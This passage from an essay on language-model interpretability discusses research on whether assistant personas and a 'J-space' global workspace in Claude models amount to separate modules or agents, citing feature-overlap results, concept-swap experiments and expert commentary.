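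They counted a feature as present in a speaker if its share of activity there was at least half its highest share in any speaker. The assistant and all four personas shared 24 features in the early layer, 20 in the middle layer and 9 in the late layer. The personas therefore became more distinct in later layers, mainly through features for their style and subject matter.

Some of the shared features were characteristic of the assistant. One, which made the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for each of the five speakers. An early feature for being an artificial system or language model was active in 47 to 98.9 per cent of samples, depending on the persona. Most of these features were almost inactive in stories.

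The features that distinguished the personas weren't exclusive to them either. When Danilov and colleagues amplified or suppressed the features for style, at least 94 per cent had a consistent effect on the ordinary assistant. Amplifying certain early features could also make the assistant return in the middle of a role-play and comment on how it would play the part.

These results are evidence against a self-contained module for each persona. They are more consistent with the model using a common speaker and adding a style, a subject and what the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode, which distinguishes speaking as a character from describing one. The mode's clearest feature was active in 7.7 per cent of the assistant's samples, more than 90 per cent of each persona's samples and all the requested stories.

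Some of the overlap may come from the task. The assistant and the personas all replied to an upset or excited user, while the stories had no such user. This could explain the shared feature for validating feelings, though it fits the feature about being a language model less well. The filtering removed features that were about equally active in all the settings, so the study probably understates what the assistant shares with story characters.

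The personas could still have small separate modules in addition to what they share. Researchers could test for these by looking for a double dissociation, for example between playing the teacher and playing the dog. Finding one would be evidence of a module for teacher-like speech, but it wouldn't establish that the model contains a teacher agent with its own goals.

### What a shared workspace is

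Specialised processes would need some way to exchange results. In global workspace theory, which neuroscientists developed to explain conscious access in the brain, many specialised processors work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with representations of words that a model is disposed to say, now or later. If h is the residual stream at some layer and h_final is the stream at the last layer, they calculated

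J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

over positions in 1,000 pieces of text. This matrix shows how a small change at one layer usually affects the end of the network. Combining it with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, and they call the activations that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space.

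The researchers tested what the directions do by swapping one concept for another. Suppose an activation has a strength of 3 along the "spider" direction and 0.5 along the "ant" direction, and the two directions are perpendicular. The swap changes these strengths to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" and "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the question. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time.

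A workspace should also let different computations use the same information. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked well for countries and poorly for numbers, so the J-space captures at most part of the information the model shares between computations.

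The J-space also accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. To test whether this small part was special, Gurnee and colleagues constructed representations of hidden concepts without using the lens and divided each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it as intended in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

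Not every computation in a language model uses the same internal representation. In one experiment, a model read a Spanish passage and researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

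Removing the strongest J-space directions had a similarly uneven effect. At the highest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with a hidden step but barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. On its own, this could mean that questions with a hidden step are easier to disrupt. The language swap is better evidence of a division, because it redirected some uses of the information and left another intact.

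### Does the workspace connect separate processes?

Gurnee and colleagues show that many computations can use the same representation, but they state that they don't provide evidence of clearly encapsulated modules outside the J-space. Their results therefore don't establish that a group of specialists reads from the workspace and writes to it. The model might produce France's capital, language and continent with three specialised circuits, or with one mechanism that takes a country and a question and retrieves the answer. Swapping the country would have the same effect in both cases, but researchers could distinguish them by looking for a double dissociation between naming capitals and naming languages.

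The Anthropic researchers invited outside experts to comment on their work, and the separate essays in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) raise related doubts. In one, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors find strong evidence that some representations are unusually available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form one unified stream, since each might become available by a different mechanism. They point out that the original theory's workspace also connects specialised modules, whereas a language model may consist of many circuits that overlap to varying degrees.

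Even if specialised processes did communicate through the J-space, they would not necessarily be agents. One might retrieve capitals and another add numbers, without either having a goal. Goldberg also counts a system whose processes can all read a shared store as a single agent.

The J-space can represent different people's viewpoints at different times. While reading a user's message, a base model tends to represent the user's viewpoint. After further training as an assistant, the model also represents the assistant's reactions, such as concern for the user's safety. But a single agent can represent several viewpoints, as a novelist does, so a shift in viewpoint doesn't require a change of agent.

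In an essay, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest testing whether a suitably partitioned model could have two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, as the two hemispheres of a split-brain patient can. Two such workspaces would be a better place to look for two agents than a dialogue in a chain of thought, because each might hold information the other couldn't read. Researchers would still have to show that each side had its own goal and chose its actions by their expected outcomes.
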